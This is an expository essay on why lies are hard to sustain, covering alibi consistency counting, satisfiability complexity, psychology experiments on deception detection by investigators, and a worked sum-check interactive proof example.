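Five yes-or-no details can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. If the suspect was there, the second rule determines the answer about Sam. The card payment can be yes or no. The phone and the mast have three permitted combinations, because the first rule excludes having the phone without using the nearby mast. There are therefore 2 × 3 = 6 completions in which the suspect was there.

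| Completion | Paid by card | Had the phone | Phone used the nearby mast | Ate with Sam | First record to contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bank statement |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Bank statement |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Bank statement |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mast log |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Mast log |
| 6 | No | No | No | Yes | Answered call |

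A bank statement showing no card payment leaves three of the six completions. Adding a mast log that places the phone across town leaves one, in which the suspect didn't have the phone and either paid in cash or somebody else paid. If a friend also rang that phone at eight and recognised the suspect's voice, none is left. All six completions include Sam, so a record placing Sam elsewhere at eight would have been enough to rule them all out.

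A truthful account can't run out of completions like this, because what actually happened fills in every detail without breaking a correct rule or contradicting an accurate record. With only these two rules, sixteen combinations are consistent with "I was not at the restaurant." The same three records reduce them to eight, then four, then two, and the last two differ only in whether the suspect ate with Sam somewhere else. A truthful person also doesn't have to search for the right combination, because they can remember the evening. But if an honest person was at the restaurant and wrongly remembers paying by card, the bank statement will contradict their story.

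A liar who picked one of the six rows at random would have one chance in six of agreeing with both the bank statement and the mast log. Real liars can do better because they know what they did. The suspect knows that the card stayed in a pocket and that the phone was across town, and so could choose the last row. But the suspect can still be caught by something they have forgotten or never knew about, such as a ten-second call or a friend who remembers it.

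Even when no completions are left, the suspect can dispute a rule instead of a detail, for example by claiming that phones often skip the nearest mast when it is busy. Without the first rule, the story again has exactly one completion: the suspect was there with Sam and the phone, didn't use the card, and the phone connected to a mast across town. *Dark Side Epistemology* describes this step as a natural one for a liar. Yudkowsky's example is creationists, who in his view find it easier to misdescribe the theory of evolution than to misdescribe almost every organism, and then go on to misdescribe how science works. Disputing a rule is risky, however, because the rule about masts applies to everybody's phone, so the detective can check it with an engineer without relying on the suspect's word.

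The count also applies to only one claim. If the rules and records are right, the detective knows when it reaches zero that the suspect wasn't at the restaurant. The suspect may still be innocent of the burglary, and can replace the alibi with another false story that has many completions, such as a walk alone.

### How hard is it to find a version that fits?

Anyone can write out a table of every combination of five yes-or-no details, since there are only 32. Each extra detail doubles the number, so fifty details have about a million billion combinations. Computer scientists use the term satisfiability for the general task of finding values for the details that obey every rule in a list, or showing that no such values exist.

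The difficulty depends heavily on the rules, as Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) explain in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*. If each rule links two details, a computer can solve the problem quickly by following what each choice forces. If each rule links three, the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast way to find one in every case would also give a fast method for a huge range of other hard problems. Nobody has such a method, and Semerjian (2007) reports in *On the freezing of variables in random constraint satisfaction problems* that researchers think one is highly unlikely to exist.

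The restaurant alibi is on the easy side of this line. The rule about the mast links three details, but the suspect insists on one of them, having been at the restaurant. The rule therefore effectively links only the other two, and requires that either the suspect didn't have the phone or the phone used the nearby mast.

NP-completeness is also a statement about the worst cases. Many cases are much easier, and modern solvers handle many large problems well. According to Zhang and colleagues, when three-detail rules are generated at random, almost every large problem has a solution if the ratio of rules to details is well below about 4.26, and almost none has one if it is well above. Solvers have the most trouble near that ratio, which for 75 details means about 320 rules. Alibis aren't random lists of rules, so the 4.26 figure doesn't apply to them, but a similar pattern seems likely. With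 few constraints, a liar can easily find a story that fits, and with very many, there is usually none to find. The search itself is the main obstacle only somewhere in between.

When a liar tells a complete story, the detective has the easier job, because checking one combination of details against the rules and records is quicker than finding one that fits. A liar who claims only to have been at the restaurant, and to remember nothing else, avoids that search. The detective then has to show that no combination of details would fit, which may mean ruling out every one.

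A liar already has one combination of details that fits everything, the truth, and has to find a second one with the incriminating detail changed. In general, knowing the first combination doesn't make the second easier to find. Suppose we add "unless it was a holiday" to every rule in a hard list, along with new rules that make every other detail "no" on a holiday. Anyone can now see one solution, in which it was a holiday and every other detail is "no." But in any second solution it was not a holiday, so the other details have to satisfy the original list. The "another solution" problem for satisfiability is therefore also NP-complete, a result that *The Three-Color and Two-Color Tantrix Rotation Puzzle Problems are NP-Complete* (2007) credits to Yato and Seta.

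For some other problems, a second solution is easy to find once you have the first. If you have a round trip that visits every town once, you can travel it backwards to get another. For others, further solutions may be harder to find. Any whole number is divisible by 1 and itself, but a third divisor may be hard to find. In *The Complexity of Computing Second Solutions* (2025), Egidy, Glaßer and Godau proved that, for any two levels of difficulty, they can construct a problem whose solutions are quick to check, but whose first solution has one level of difficulty to find and whose second has the other. Farhat's *The Complexity of Finding Additional Solutions* (2026) extended this result to any fixed number of solutions.

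Both papers use artificial problems, so they don't establish how hard it is to invent an alibi. They do rule out a general argument that lying must be easy, or that it must be hard, for someone who knows the truth.

### Changing one detail of a true story

Most liars keep the true story and change as little of it as they can, rather than searching through combinations of details. How well this works depends on how many other details have to change as a result.

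Semerjian studies this quantity under the name "minimal size of a rearrangement." Start with a valid solution and pick a detail to change. Among all the valid solutions in which that detail is different, find the one closest to the original, and count the details on which the two differ. In symbols, for a solution σ and a detail i,

nᵢ(σ) = min { d(σ, τ) : τ is a solution and τᵢ ≠ σᵢ },

where d(σ, τ) is the number of details on which σ and τ differ.

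Suppose the truth is that the suspect wasn't at the restaurant, didn't use the card, had the phone, was out of range of the nearby mast and didn't eat with Sam. If the suspect claims to have been there, the detail about Sam must change too, and so must the one about either the phone or the mast, which makes at least three changes. The suspect should lie about the phone, because the phone company has a log that could expose a lie about the mast. The number of changes therefore matters less than whether a liar can avoid changing anything on record. Lying about the phone works here until the detective learns about the call.

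In random problems with few constraints, changing one detail typically requires only a small rearrangement, however large the problem is. As the constraints increase, the rearrangements grow, and past a certain point many grow without limit as the problem gets larger. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) describes the mechanism. Changing one tightly constrained detail breaks at least one rule, so another detail in that rule has to change, which may break a further rule, and so on. Physicists call such details "frozen." *Frozen variables in random boolean constraint satisfaction problems* (Molloy and Restrepo, 2012) determines exactly where freezing begins for one family of random problems whose rules each link a large number of details. In almost every solution, the share of frozen details is close to zero below that threshold and a fixed fraction above it.

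This makes Yudkowsky's second premise more precise. The more tightly constrained a story is, the more a lie in it requires other lies. An ordinary evening is probably loosely constrained, at least for a detective with only three records. A pebble is much more tightly constrained for a geologist, who knows more rules.

A liar can alter little by changing only the date of a real event. If the suspect ate at the restaurant with Sam on Tuesday and the burglary was on Wednesday, the suspect can describe Tuesday's dinner and say it happened on Wednesday. The details about the food, the waiter and the route home are true and fit together, and Sam remembers them too, so only dated records can expose the lie.

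People who think of themselves as good liars report doing something similar. In *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, Verigin, Meijer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 194 people, of whom 68 rated their ability to deceive at eight or more out of ten. These 68 most often reported embedding lies in truthful information, keeping the story clear and simple, and making it plausible. They were also more likely than other participants to report giving details that nobody can verify. The survey didn't test whether these strategies work.

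An experiment on 78 Italian students offers weak evidence that lies are harder to detect when they are mixed with truth. Caso, Cavagnis and colleagues (2023), in *Cues to deception*, had a third of the students describe an unusual day truthfully, a third lie about all of it, and a third lie about either the morning or the afternoon. The researchers counted "complications," which are details that make a story less tidy, such as a delayed train. Truthful students averaged 8.3 complications, those who lied about half the day 6.5, and those who lied throughout 5.0. Only the difference between the truthful students and those who lied throughout was statistically significant. With 26 people in each group, though, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference between the truthful students and those who lied about half the day.

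Students who lied about half the day rated their effort in preparing at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 54 for those who lied about everything and 42 for those who told the truth. Someone who mixes truth and lies has to make the two fit together. Changing one detail is a much smaller lie than changing half a day, and might take less preparation.

### Four burdens on a liar

People who claim that lying is hard may have any of several difficulties in mind, and these depend on different things.

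| Burden | Does it need checkable facts? | Does preparation remove it? | Does greater ability remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a story | No | Mostly | Yes, if a fitting story exists |
| Remembering it | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Coordinating with accomplices | No, but the questioner must separate them | Only for questions they expect | Partly |
| Fitting records not yet seen | Yes | Only if the liar can find out what the records show | Partly |

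Inventing a story takes effort even when nobody can check it. In Caso and colleagues' experiment, the interviewer knew only the day and a title for the event, yet both groups of liars rated the interview about twice as difficult as truthful students did (46 and 50, compared with 25). Nerves may explain some of the difference. A liar who prepares can do most of the inventing beforehand, and one who is quick and imaginative enough could do it on the spot.

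Liars have to remember their stories because they may be questioned again. According to the review *Verbal Lie Detection*, liars keep their stories simple partly because they may face repeated interviews, and partly because every extra detail may give investigators a lead. A liar can solve the memory problem by writing the story down, and a liar with a perfect memory wouldn't have the problem. Honest people seldom have such notes, because the events seemed unimportant at the time.

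A well-known story about coordinating a lie is the story of Susanna, which is in the Book of Daniel in Catholic Bibles but not Protestant ones. In *Daniel, Chapter 13*, as published by the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, two elders hide in a garden to watch Susanna, a married woman, and threaten to accuse her of adultery unless she sleeps with them. She refuses and screams, and people run in from the house. The next day the elders testify that they saw her with a young man.

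Their joint story is a good one, and much of it is true. Susanna did come into the garden with two maids and send them away with the gates shut, as the maids could have confirmed. The elders explain the missing evidence by saying that the young man was too strong for them to hold, that he opened the gates and ran off, and that Susanna wouldn't give his name. The assembly believes them because they are elders and judges, and condemns her to death without looking for the completion that her account had. One of Yudkowsky's commenters argued that a well-prepared lie from a person of higher standing can make people who tell the truth look like liars, and the first half of this trial fits that description.

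Daniel, still a boy, then has the elders separated and asks each which tree the couple were under. One says a mastic tree and the other an oak. The assembly takes this as proof that both are lying, frees Susanna and puts the elders to death.

Daniel consulted no record and nobody inspected the garden, where no tree could have shown whether a couple had been under it. He relied on the elders' two answers, which they couldn't adjust to each other because he questioned them separately. To the first elder, the second's answer was rather like a bank statement he could neither read nor change. Liars can therefore face the burden of coordinating their stories even without a record of the event, but only if something is outside each speaker's control. If Daniel had questioned them together, the second elder could have agreed with the first.

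An honest mistake could explain the disagreement, as it could any contradiction, but a note in the edition points out that a mastic is small and an oak is majestic, which makes a mistake less likely. More questions would have helped distinguish liars from honest witnesses. Suppose that two liars who haven't discussed a question each pick at random from ten plausible answers, and that honest witnesses agree nine times in ten. The liars match on one question one time in ten, but on three independent questions they all match only one time in a thousand. Honest witnesses match on all three about 73 percent of the time.

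This works only if the liars haven't discussed the questions. The elders could have agreed on a tree in a few seconds, which would have made the question useless. They could also have agreed to say they were too far away to notice. Greater ability helps a little with unexpected questions, because accomplices who know each other well can guess each other's answers. It helps most if they reason alike, since two people who both pick the most obvious tree will match without planning to.

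Records that the liar hasn't seen are harder to deal with. A capable liar can list the traces that an evening usually leaves, choose a story that avoids them, and fill in the rest faster than other people if there is a consistent way to do so. But even the best reasoner can't work out by reasoning alone whether the friend who rang at eight has spoken to the police. Questioners can use this by withholding a record until the suspect has committed to a story. For a similar reason, some mathematical proof systems use challenges that the prover can't predict.

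Once no version of the restaurant story fits the records, even a skilled liar can't find one that does. The suspect then has to drop the claim of being at the restaurant or persuade the detective that a rule or a record is wrong, perhaps by arguing that the friend mistook someone else's voice for the suspect's.

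## What experiments with human liars found

Since the 1990s, psychologists have staged small events, had some participants lie about them, and compared the liars' interviews with those of people who told the truth. The researchers know what happened, so they can measure each of the four kinds of consistency separately. Three kinds can be checked using only the participants' own words, and adult liars usually do about as well on these as honest people unless the interviewer takes special measures. Liars do much worse on the fourth, agreement with the evidence.

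### Liars repeat and honest people reconstruct

In 1999 the psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed an explanation they called the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. Liars know that a contradiction would look bad, so they settle on a story and repeat it. Honest people try to remember the event again each time, which means rebuilding it from fragments. A second attempt may bring back something the first one missed, leave something else out, or get a detail wrong. Honest accounts should therefore vary at least as much as invented ones.

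In one experiment, participants watched a staged violent incident and gave three interviews over eleven days, with half of them lying to protect the culprits. The researchers found no direct contradictions in the statements they analysed, from liars or honest participants. In another experiment, pairs of participants either had lunch together or only claimed they had, and two rounds of interviews produced three contradictions in total. People added details in later interviews, but liars added more in the first experiment and honest people added more in the second. This may be because the honest participants in the first experiment had plenty of time to prepare. When eleven-year-olds described a magic show they had either seen or imagined, those who had seen it dropped and added more details between interviews than those who had imagined it.

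Changes like these are a poor reason to doubt someone, because most of the details involved are true. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes a memory experiment by Gilbert and Fisher, in which people recalled the same event twice with different prompts. Details people added the second time were 87 percent accurate, and details they dropped were 93 percent accurate, compared with 95 percent for details they repeated. Contradictory details were rare and only 49 percent accurate, about what you would expect if one of the two conflicting versions is usually right.

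Liars who share a story can also match each other well. In 1994 Wagenaar and Dalderop sent six pairs of people to the zoo and asked six other pairs to invent a visit, then had everyone interviewed alone. The lying pairs agreed with each other more than the honest pairs did. The sample was small and they never published the study, but lying pairs in the lunch experiment also overlapped more. Among children, however, pairs who had really shared an experience agreed more than pairs who had made one up, both at ages eight to ten and at ages twelve and thirteen. Younger liars may not realise how much matching matters, or may be worse at arranging it.

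Psychologists who reviewed this research in 2014 calculated how many times as common consistent details were in honest statements as in deceptive ones. This ratio, which they called the diagnostic value, works like the multiplier on the odds for the waiters' reports. The values ranged from 0.5, in the zoo study, to 2.0, in a study of young children. If a detective thinks a suspect is equally likely to be lying or honest, evidence with a value of 2.0 raises the probability of honesty to 0.67, and evidence with a value of 0.5 lowers it to 0.33. A properly conducted eyewitness identification has a value of around 15, which would raise an even chance to 0.94. Inconsistency was a better sign of lying in a few experiments, with values between 4.0 and 8.4, but participants in those experiments either answered automated questions or had to describe a route backwards.

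*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines results from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. The table's middle column gives the average gap in consistency between honest people and liars, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread among individuals). The last column converts each gap into the share of people that the best possible cut-off score would classify correctly. This assumes that half the people are lying and that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width.

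| What the researchers compared | Gap, in standard deviations | Correct verdicts with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 54% |
| Repeated statements by one person | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different suspects | 0.39 (not statistically significant) | 58% |
| Statements and evidence | 1.38 | 75% |

Liars and honest people differed in how consistent the details were within one statement, but this difference was not robust and came mainly from contradictions, which were rare. For repeated statements, the data were nearly ten times more likely if liars and honest people are equally consistent than if they differ. For groups of suspects, the evidence was too mixed to show whether they differ.

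So a detective who relied on consistency between a suspect's interviews would do about as well as chance. People who judge from a speaker's behaviour do only a little better, at 54 percent, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018).

### Questions the liars hadn't prepared for

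Liars can repeat only the details they have already decided on. Daniel used this when he separated the elders and asked about the tree. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij and colleagues (2009) tried much the same thing on pairs who claimed to have had lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs had eaten there, and others had invented the meal. The interviewer began with questions anybody would expect, such as what they did in the restaurant. The interviewer then asked who finished eating first and where they had sat in relation to the front door, and had them draw the layout of the room.

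Lying pairs gave answers that matched as well as those of honest pairs on the expected questions but contradicted each other more on the unexpected ones. Using the answers to the unexpected questions, the researchers could classify up to 80 percent of participants correctly, and the drawings worked particularly well. Like Daniel's questioning, the method needed no record of the event.

An unexpected task can also expose a liar who has no accomplice. In a 2011 experiment, Leins and colleagues had participants describe the layout of a restaurant and then sketch it. The sketches by people who had eaten there matched their descriptions better than the liars' sketches did. A year later, the same group interviewed people twice about a room where some of them had switched on a radio and completed a puzzle. The liars, who had not done so, were less consistent overall, especially when they had to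 describe the room in one interview and draw it in the other. The researchers argue that someone who has seen a room can use that memory for either task, whereas a liar has only an idea of the room and has to convert it from words to a picture. The liar has to do this extra work even though the researchers compare the drawing only with the liar's own words.

But the method is less dependable than these results suggest. The differences between liars and honest people were mostly small to medium, and two later experiments that asked unexpected questions in three interviews found that liars were as consistent as honest people. Masip and colleagues suggest this was because the questions were the same each time, and so unexpected only once, and because the interviews followed one another almost immediately, giving liars no time to forget their answers.

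Interviewers may also fail to notice a difference that researchers can find in transcripts. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) gave interviewers unanticipated questions to ask, but the interviewers still judged who was lying no better than chance.

Masip's group had earlier designed an interview to make answers as hard as possible to repeat, in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (2016). Twenty-four participants did four innocent tasks with an experimenter, while another 24 committed a mock crime and then claimed to have done the tasks. Before the interview, the guilty participants could ask the experimenter anything about the tasks, and they asked mainly about the core of the story. The interviewer then asked everyone sixteen short questions, half about central matters, such as what the first task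 was, and half about incidental ones, such as how many chairs were in the office. Participants had to answer quickly, with a stopwatch running. A week later, without warning, an interviewer asked them the same questions again.

This time the liars changed their answers more than honest participants did, and a statistical model using only consistency classified 69 percent of the 48 people correctly. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the difference was larger for central questions, which the liars had prepared for. Because the researchers knew the tasks and the room, they could also score how many answers were correct. A model using that score instead of consistency classified over 90 percent of people correctly. Both analyses used the same suspects, questions and interviews, so this is an unusually direct comparison between consistency and agreement with the facts.

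Evasiveness worked nearly as well as a cue, and it didn't require scoring answers as right or wrong. Liars more often said "I don't remember," for example, or said there was no poster when the interviewer asked which wall it was on. Evasiveness alone was enough to classify 87 percent of participants correctly. Counting an answer as a sign of honesty only if it was both consistent and not evasive raised that to 94 percent. But the researchers knew what was in the room when they chose the questions. An interviewer who had never seen it might not have thought to ask about a poster, and would have had less reason to suspect someone who couldn't remember one.

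The interviewers themselves judged only 54 percent of the participants correctly. This comparison is slightly unfair, because no interviewer questioned the same suspect twice and could compare the two sets of answers. Masip and colleagues later gave transcripts of both interviews to 475 students and 142 police officers. Readers given no instructions were correct about 75 percent of the time, and those told to look for both inconsistency and evasion did best. The officers showed the same pattern as the students.

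### Evidence that the suspect hasn't seen

The largest gap in the table depends on how interviewers use their evidence. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Maria Hartwig and colleagues, guilty participants stole a wallet from a briefcase in a video shop. Innocent participants had to move the briefcase to look for a film in the same shop. Both groups could leave fingerprints on the briefcase, so the prints looked incriminating but could have an innocent explanation.

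A week later, an interviewer questioned everyone, disclosing the evidence either at the start or at the end. When liars heard the evidence first, their stories fitted it as well as the honest participants' stories did, but when they heard it last, the fit was significantly worse.

This is because a thief who knows about the fingerprints can safely admit to moving the briefcase while looking for a film. A thief who doesn't know about them has to choose whether to mention the briefcase. Mentioning it puts the thief next to the stolen wallet, perhaps needlessly, but denying any contact with it will contradict the fingerprints if there are any. Honest participants, however, can mention the briefcase without giving anything away. In the restaurant alibi example, a detective who begins by reading out the bank statement tells the suspect which three of the six completions to avoid.

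Hartwig and colleagues developed this into an interviewing method called Strategic Use of Evidence. Before the interview, the investigator lists possible innocent explanations for each piece of evidence. The investigator then asks the suspect for a free account, asks questions that would bring out those explanations if they were true, and reveals the evidence only afterwards. A suspect who has already denied touching the briefcase can't easily explain the fingerprints by saying they moved it.

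In 2006 the group tested the method with 82 police trainees, 41 of whom were trained to use it. Each trainee interviewed one mock suspect. The trained interviewers judged 35 of their 41 suspects correctly (85.4 percent), and the untrained interviewers judged 23 of 41 correctly (56.1 percent). Training had no significant effect on how well honest suspects' statements fitted the evidence, but liars contradicted the evidence more when a trained interviewer questioned them. With 41 verdicts in each group, neither percentage is precise, but a difference of twelve verdicts is unlikely to be due to chance.

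The gap between liars and honest people also depends on how the interviewer asks. In a 2011 experiment, it was smallest when the interviewer asked only for a free account and largest when the interviewer asked only specific questions. A liar giving a free account can leave out the briefcase, but a liar who is asked directly whether they touched it has to make a claim that can be checked against the fingerprints.

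Interviewers can also reveal evidence in stages. Granhag, Strömwall, Willén and Hartwig (2013) compared early disclosure, late disclosure and stepwise disclosure, in which the interviewer describes the same piece of evidence with increasing strength and precision. In a burglary case, the interviewer might begin by saying that someone saw the suspect in the neighbourhood, and end by saying that video footage shows the suspect entering the house. A liar who adjusts the story at each step will give versions that contradict one another, so checkable evidence can also make a lie internally inconsistent.

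Participants either stole a book from a shop or only checked its price. Liars contradicted themselves more than honest people did under late and stepwise disclosure, but not under early disclosure. The gap was widest under stepwise disclosure. In this experiment and a companion study of groups of three suspects, every gap under stepwise disclosure was above 0.80 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large.

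However, the bookshop experiment found a large gap in statement-evidence consistency mainly because honest participants' accounts fitted the evidence unusually well under stepwise disclosure. The researchers had expected a different explanation. Liars' accounts fitted the evidence nearly as well under stepwise disclosure as when they heard it at the start. Perhaps liars adjusted their accounts as the evidence became clearer, in which case an interviewer would have to rely on catching the adjustments.

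Later work mostly supports holding evidence back. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz, 2021) found that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more when interviewers disclose it late or gradually than when they disclose it early. But the review also found signs that smaller studies reported larger effects. That can happen when researchers publish small studies mainly if they find an effect, so the true benefit may be smaller than the reported average.

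In a more recent trial at the University of Twente, Polman, Luther and colleagues held video interviews with 101 people, all playing guilty suspects (*Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies*, 2024). Late disclosure again produced more contradictions, both with the evidence and within the suspects' own statements. It didn't damage rapport, but it didn't bring out more new information either. Because nobody played an innocent suspect, the trial couldn't measure how often late disclosure would lead an honest person who had forgotten touching a briefcase to contradict the evidence.

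Trained investigators can learn to do this too. *Proximity-based evidence disclosure* describes a two-day course for US investigators, who interviewed mock subjects before and after it. After the course, they bluffed less about their evidence and drew out more statements that reliably contradicted it. Bluffing less matters because guilty suspects respond to the evidence they think the interviewer has. A University of Gothenburg article, *Strategic presentation of evidence makes criminal suspects reveal more information*, describes a method based on this, in which the interviewer uses evidence to persuade suspects that withholding information won't help them.

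The police can't always withhold their evidence. British law requires some disclosure before an interview, and Sandham (2020) points out in *Improving professional observers veracity judgments* that this gives guilty people ample opportunity to prepare and practise a script. Disclosure protects innocent suspects, who may need to know what they have to explain, but it also removes much of the advantage that these experiments measure.

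### What liars choose to mention

A liar who doesn't know what evidence exists can still choose what to talk about. Aldert Vrij, Galit Nahari and Ronald Fisher based the Verifiability Approach on a dilemma that liars face. Liars want to give plenty of detail because people find detailed stories more convincing, but details that an investigator can check may expose them. The obvious solution is to give many details that nobody can check.

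Researchers using the Verifiability Approach count a detail as checkable if the speaker did something with or in front of a named person, if a camera recorded it, or if it left a trace such as a phone call or receipt. *Applying the Verifiability Approach to Deception Detection in Alibi Witness Situations* (Vernham, Vrij and colleagues, 2020) contrasts seeing some joggers in a park with meeting George from rugby on the way in at 9:15, which an investigator can check by asking George.

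Nahari and colleagues had only 38 participants in the first test of the approach. They correctly classified 79 percent of them by counting checkable details, but only 63 percent by counting all details. Two meta-analyses in 2021 provided stronger evidence for the difference but suggested it was smaller than in the first test.

The first of these, *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues, 2021), found that honest people gave more checkable details than liars, by 0.42 standard deviations, across 20 comparisons with 1,532 participants. The second, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (Verschuere and colleagues, 2021), found a difference of 0.49 standard deviations across 28 comparisons. With a difference of either size, a cut-off on the number of checkable details would classify just under 60 percent of people correctly, under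 the same assumptions as in the table.

Neither meta-analysis found that uncheckable details distinguish liars from honest people. But Verschuere and colleagues' data on this were about equally likely whether or not a real difference exists, so they don't rule one out. Liars leave out checkable details, but it is unclear whether they also add uncheckable ones to compensate.

Verschuere and colleagues also found a much larger effect when the statement was a suspect's alibi, and a smaller one when participants had an incentive to appear credible. A real suspect usually gives an alibi and has a strong incentive to appear credible, so it is hard to know whether the effect in a police station would be larger or smaller than the average.

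In most of these studies, coders count the details that someone could check, but nobody checks them. A liar who understands this can supply details that look checkable. In *It wasn't me, check the cameras!* (2023), participants imagined being suspects in minor crimes and chose a reply to convince the police. Those who imagined being guilty were more likely than the others to choose replies that seemed checkable but weren't. They didn't face a real officer, but an actual suspect who knows a camera is broken could easily refer the police to it.

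Warning people that someone may check their statements has had mixed effects. According to *Verbal Lie Detection*, asking interviewees to include checkable details widens the gap between honest people and liars, because honest people respond more to the request. But *The verifiability approach to detection of malingered physical symptoms* reports that many people faking an illness named false witnesses when warned that their statements might be assessed for checkable details. The fakers no longer differed significantly from people with real symptoms.

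Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2016), in *Please be Honest and Provide Evidence*, had 96 people submit an insurance claim for theft online. Telling claimants to provide evidence that they had owned the stolen items didn't make them more honest either, but having them first read out a promise to be truthful did.

Checkable details can mislead when an alibi is true for only one of the two people giving it. In an experiment by Vernham and colleagues, 30 pairs of friends completed a quiz together around a park. In another 29 pairs, one friend did the quiz alone while the other stole £20 from an office, and both then claimed to have been in the park. The friend who did the quiz could truthfully give many checkable details, but these showed only where that friend had been. The researchers therefore counted separately the details that could prove the two were together, such as a mention of a camera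 that would have filmed them both. Honest pairs gave more of these details than lying pairs did, and gave still more when they wrote a joint statement. Writing jointly did not increase the number lying pairs gave.

Further experiments have found the expected pattern in other groups, though not everywhere. In *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception*, honest participants named an average of 6.09 sources that an investigator could check, and liars named 2.66. But South Asian participants speaking their first language named fewer (4.12) than those speaking a second language (5.29), so a cut-off that suits one group might misjudge another. *Verifiable information in truthful statements* (2025) reports no such difference between truthful native and non-native speakers, or between honest people in neutral interviews and those giving alibis. The approach failed completely in *The Lies we Live*,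 an experiment on people lying about their occupation.

### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Most participants in this research are students who have done something trivial because an experimenter told them to. They have permission to lie and face only minor consequences if they are caught. In Masip's 2016 experiment, participants who failed to convince the interviewer had to write about an unpleasant topic. Real suspects have more to fear and more reason to prepare. Fear may also make some innocent suspects hesitate or avoid giving details. Palena and colleagues called in 2021 for field studies of the Verifiability Approach, and laboratory results alone can't show how it would perform with real suspects.

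The proportion of liars is artificial too. Researchers usually make half of their participants guilty, but the police seldom question people at random, and some legal psychologists have estimated that closer to 95 percent of suspects are guilty. Nobody can know the true figure, but it greatly affects how likely a verdict of guilt or innocence is to be correct.

Suppose an interviewer correctly identifies 85 percent of liars and 85 percent of honest people. If half the suspects are lying, 85 percent of the people the interviewer clears will be honest. If 95 in 100 are lying, the interviewer will clear about fourteen liars and four honest people, so less than a quarter of those cleared will be honest. An interviewer who called all 100 suspects liars would be right 95 percent of the time but would wrongly accuse every honest person. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of an interviewing method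 unless we also know how many suspects are lying and how often the method misjudges honest ones.

Some weaknesses of laboratory experiments affect some findings more than others. The effect of hiding evidence depends on the liar not knowing what it shows, and students and career criminals can both be unaware of what a camera recorded. Practice and motivation seem more likely to change how well liars remember or improvise a story.

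### Which burdens show up in the data

The effort of inventing a story affects how liars perform, as well as how hard they rate the interview. They do worse than honest people on a second task during an interview, and observers find lies easier to spot when speakers have to tell their stories backwards. Preparation doesn't always remove the difficulty. In an automated test by Walczyk and colleagues, the odds of giving consistent answers were ten times as high for honest people as for unrehearsed liars, and eight times as high as for rehearsed liars. In ordinary interviews, though, the effort of inventing a story has made very little difference to its consistency.

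The evidence that liars struggle to remember their stories is weaker. They cope well when they know another interview is coming. Masip's group got them to change their answers noticeably more than honest people only by repeating the interview unexpectedly after a week and requiring quick answers to narrow questions. Lying pairs also coordinate well until someone asks about a detail they haven't discussed. Without records, then, the difficulty of remembering a story or coordinating it with a partner depends on surprise, and a liar can reduce it by preparing well.

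The evidence is by far the strongest for the fourth burden, fitting a story to records the liar hasn't seen. This burden explains why the same liars can look honest or dishonest depending on when an interviewer reveals fingerprint evidence. But it applies only to claims the liar makes, and a liar may not need to make a false one.

Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, had 145 participants follow a person who met two others. Some participants reported everything, while the liars left out one or both meetings and described the rest truthfully. The researchers compared only the parts that both groups could describe truthfully. Liars still gave more details that anyone could have guessed, such as eventually arriving at the park, so leaving things out did affect how they talked. But everything they said would have matched a record of the walk. An investigator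 with footage of the second meeting could have noticed that an account left it out, but would still have had to find out whether the participant was hiding it or had forgotten it.

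## Proof protocols in which a lie must meet one checkable value

The liars in these experiments did worst when an interviewer held evidence they hadn't seen, but no interviewer can be sure that a false story will include a claim that can be checked against that evidence. For mathematical claims, computer scientists have designed protocols that come close to guaranteeing such a check. A speaker who gives a false answer and keeps every later answer consistent with it will almost certainly end up making a false claim about a number that the questioner can calculate alone.

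These protocols are interactive proofs, which date from 1985. A powerful computer, the prover, sends the claimed result of a long calculation to a much weaker computer, the verifier. The verifier can't repeat the calculation, but it can send queries, some of them random, before it accepts or rejects the result. The protocol must be complete, meaning that a prover with the right result can get the verifier to accept it. It must also be sound, meaning that the verifier has only a small chance of accepting a wrong result, whatever the prover sends.

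Soundness has to hold even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Such a prover can easily invent and remember a story, so if lying is still hard for it, the difficulty must have another source.

### The sum-check protocol

In the sum-check protocol, the verifier needs the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. When there are many variables, the verifier can calculate any one of these values but not all of them, so it asks the prover for the total.

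Two variables are enough to show the steps. Let g(x, y) = x + y. When x and y are each 0 or 1, the four values of g are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and their true sum is 4. All arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning that we divide each result by 101 and keep the remainder. Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 5.

1. The verifier asks for the formula that remains after adding over y and leaving x open. Writing X for the open variable, the true formula is 2X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4. The prover needs a total of 5, so it sends 3X + 1, whose values are 1 and 4. The verifier adds them and finds no contradiction.
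2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 as a challenge and gets 7. Putting 7 into 3X + 1 gives 22, so the prover is now claiming that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 22. The true total is 15.
3. The verifier asks for the formula with x fixed at 7 and y left open. The true formula is X + 7, but the prover sends 8X + 7. Its values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 15, which add up to 22, so this check passes too.
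4. The second challenge is 10. Putting 10 into 8X + 7 gives 87, so the prover is now claiming that g(7, 10) = 87.
5. The verifier computes g(7, 10) itself, gets 17, and rejects the claim.

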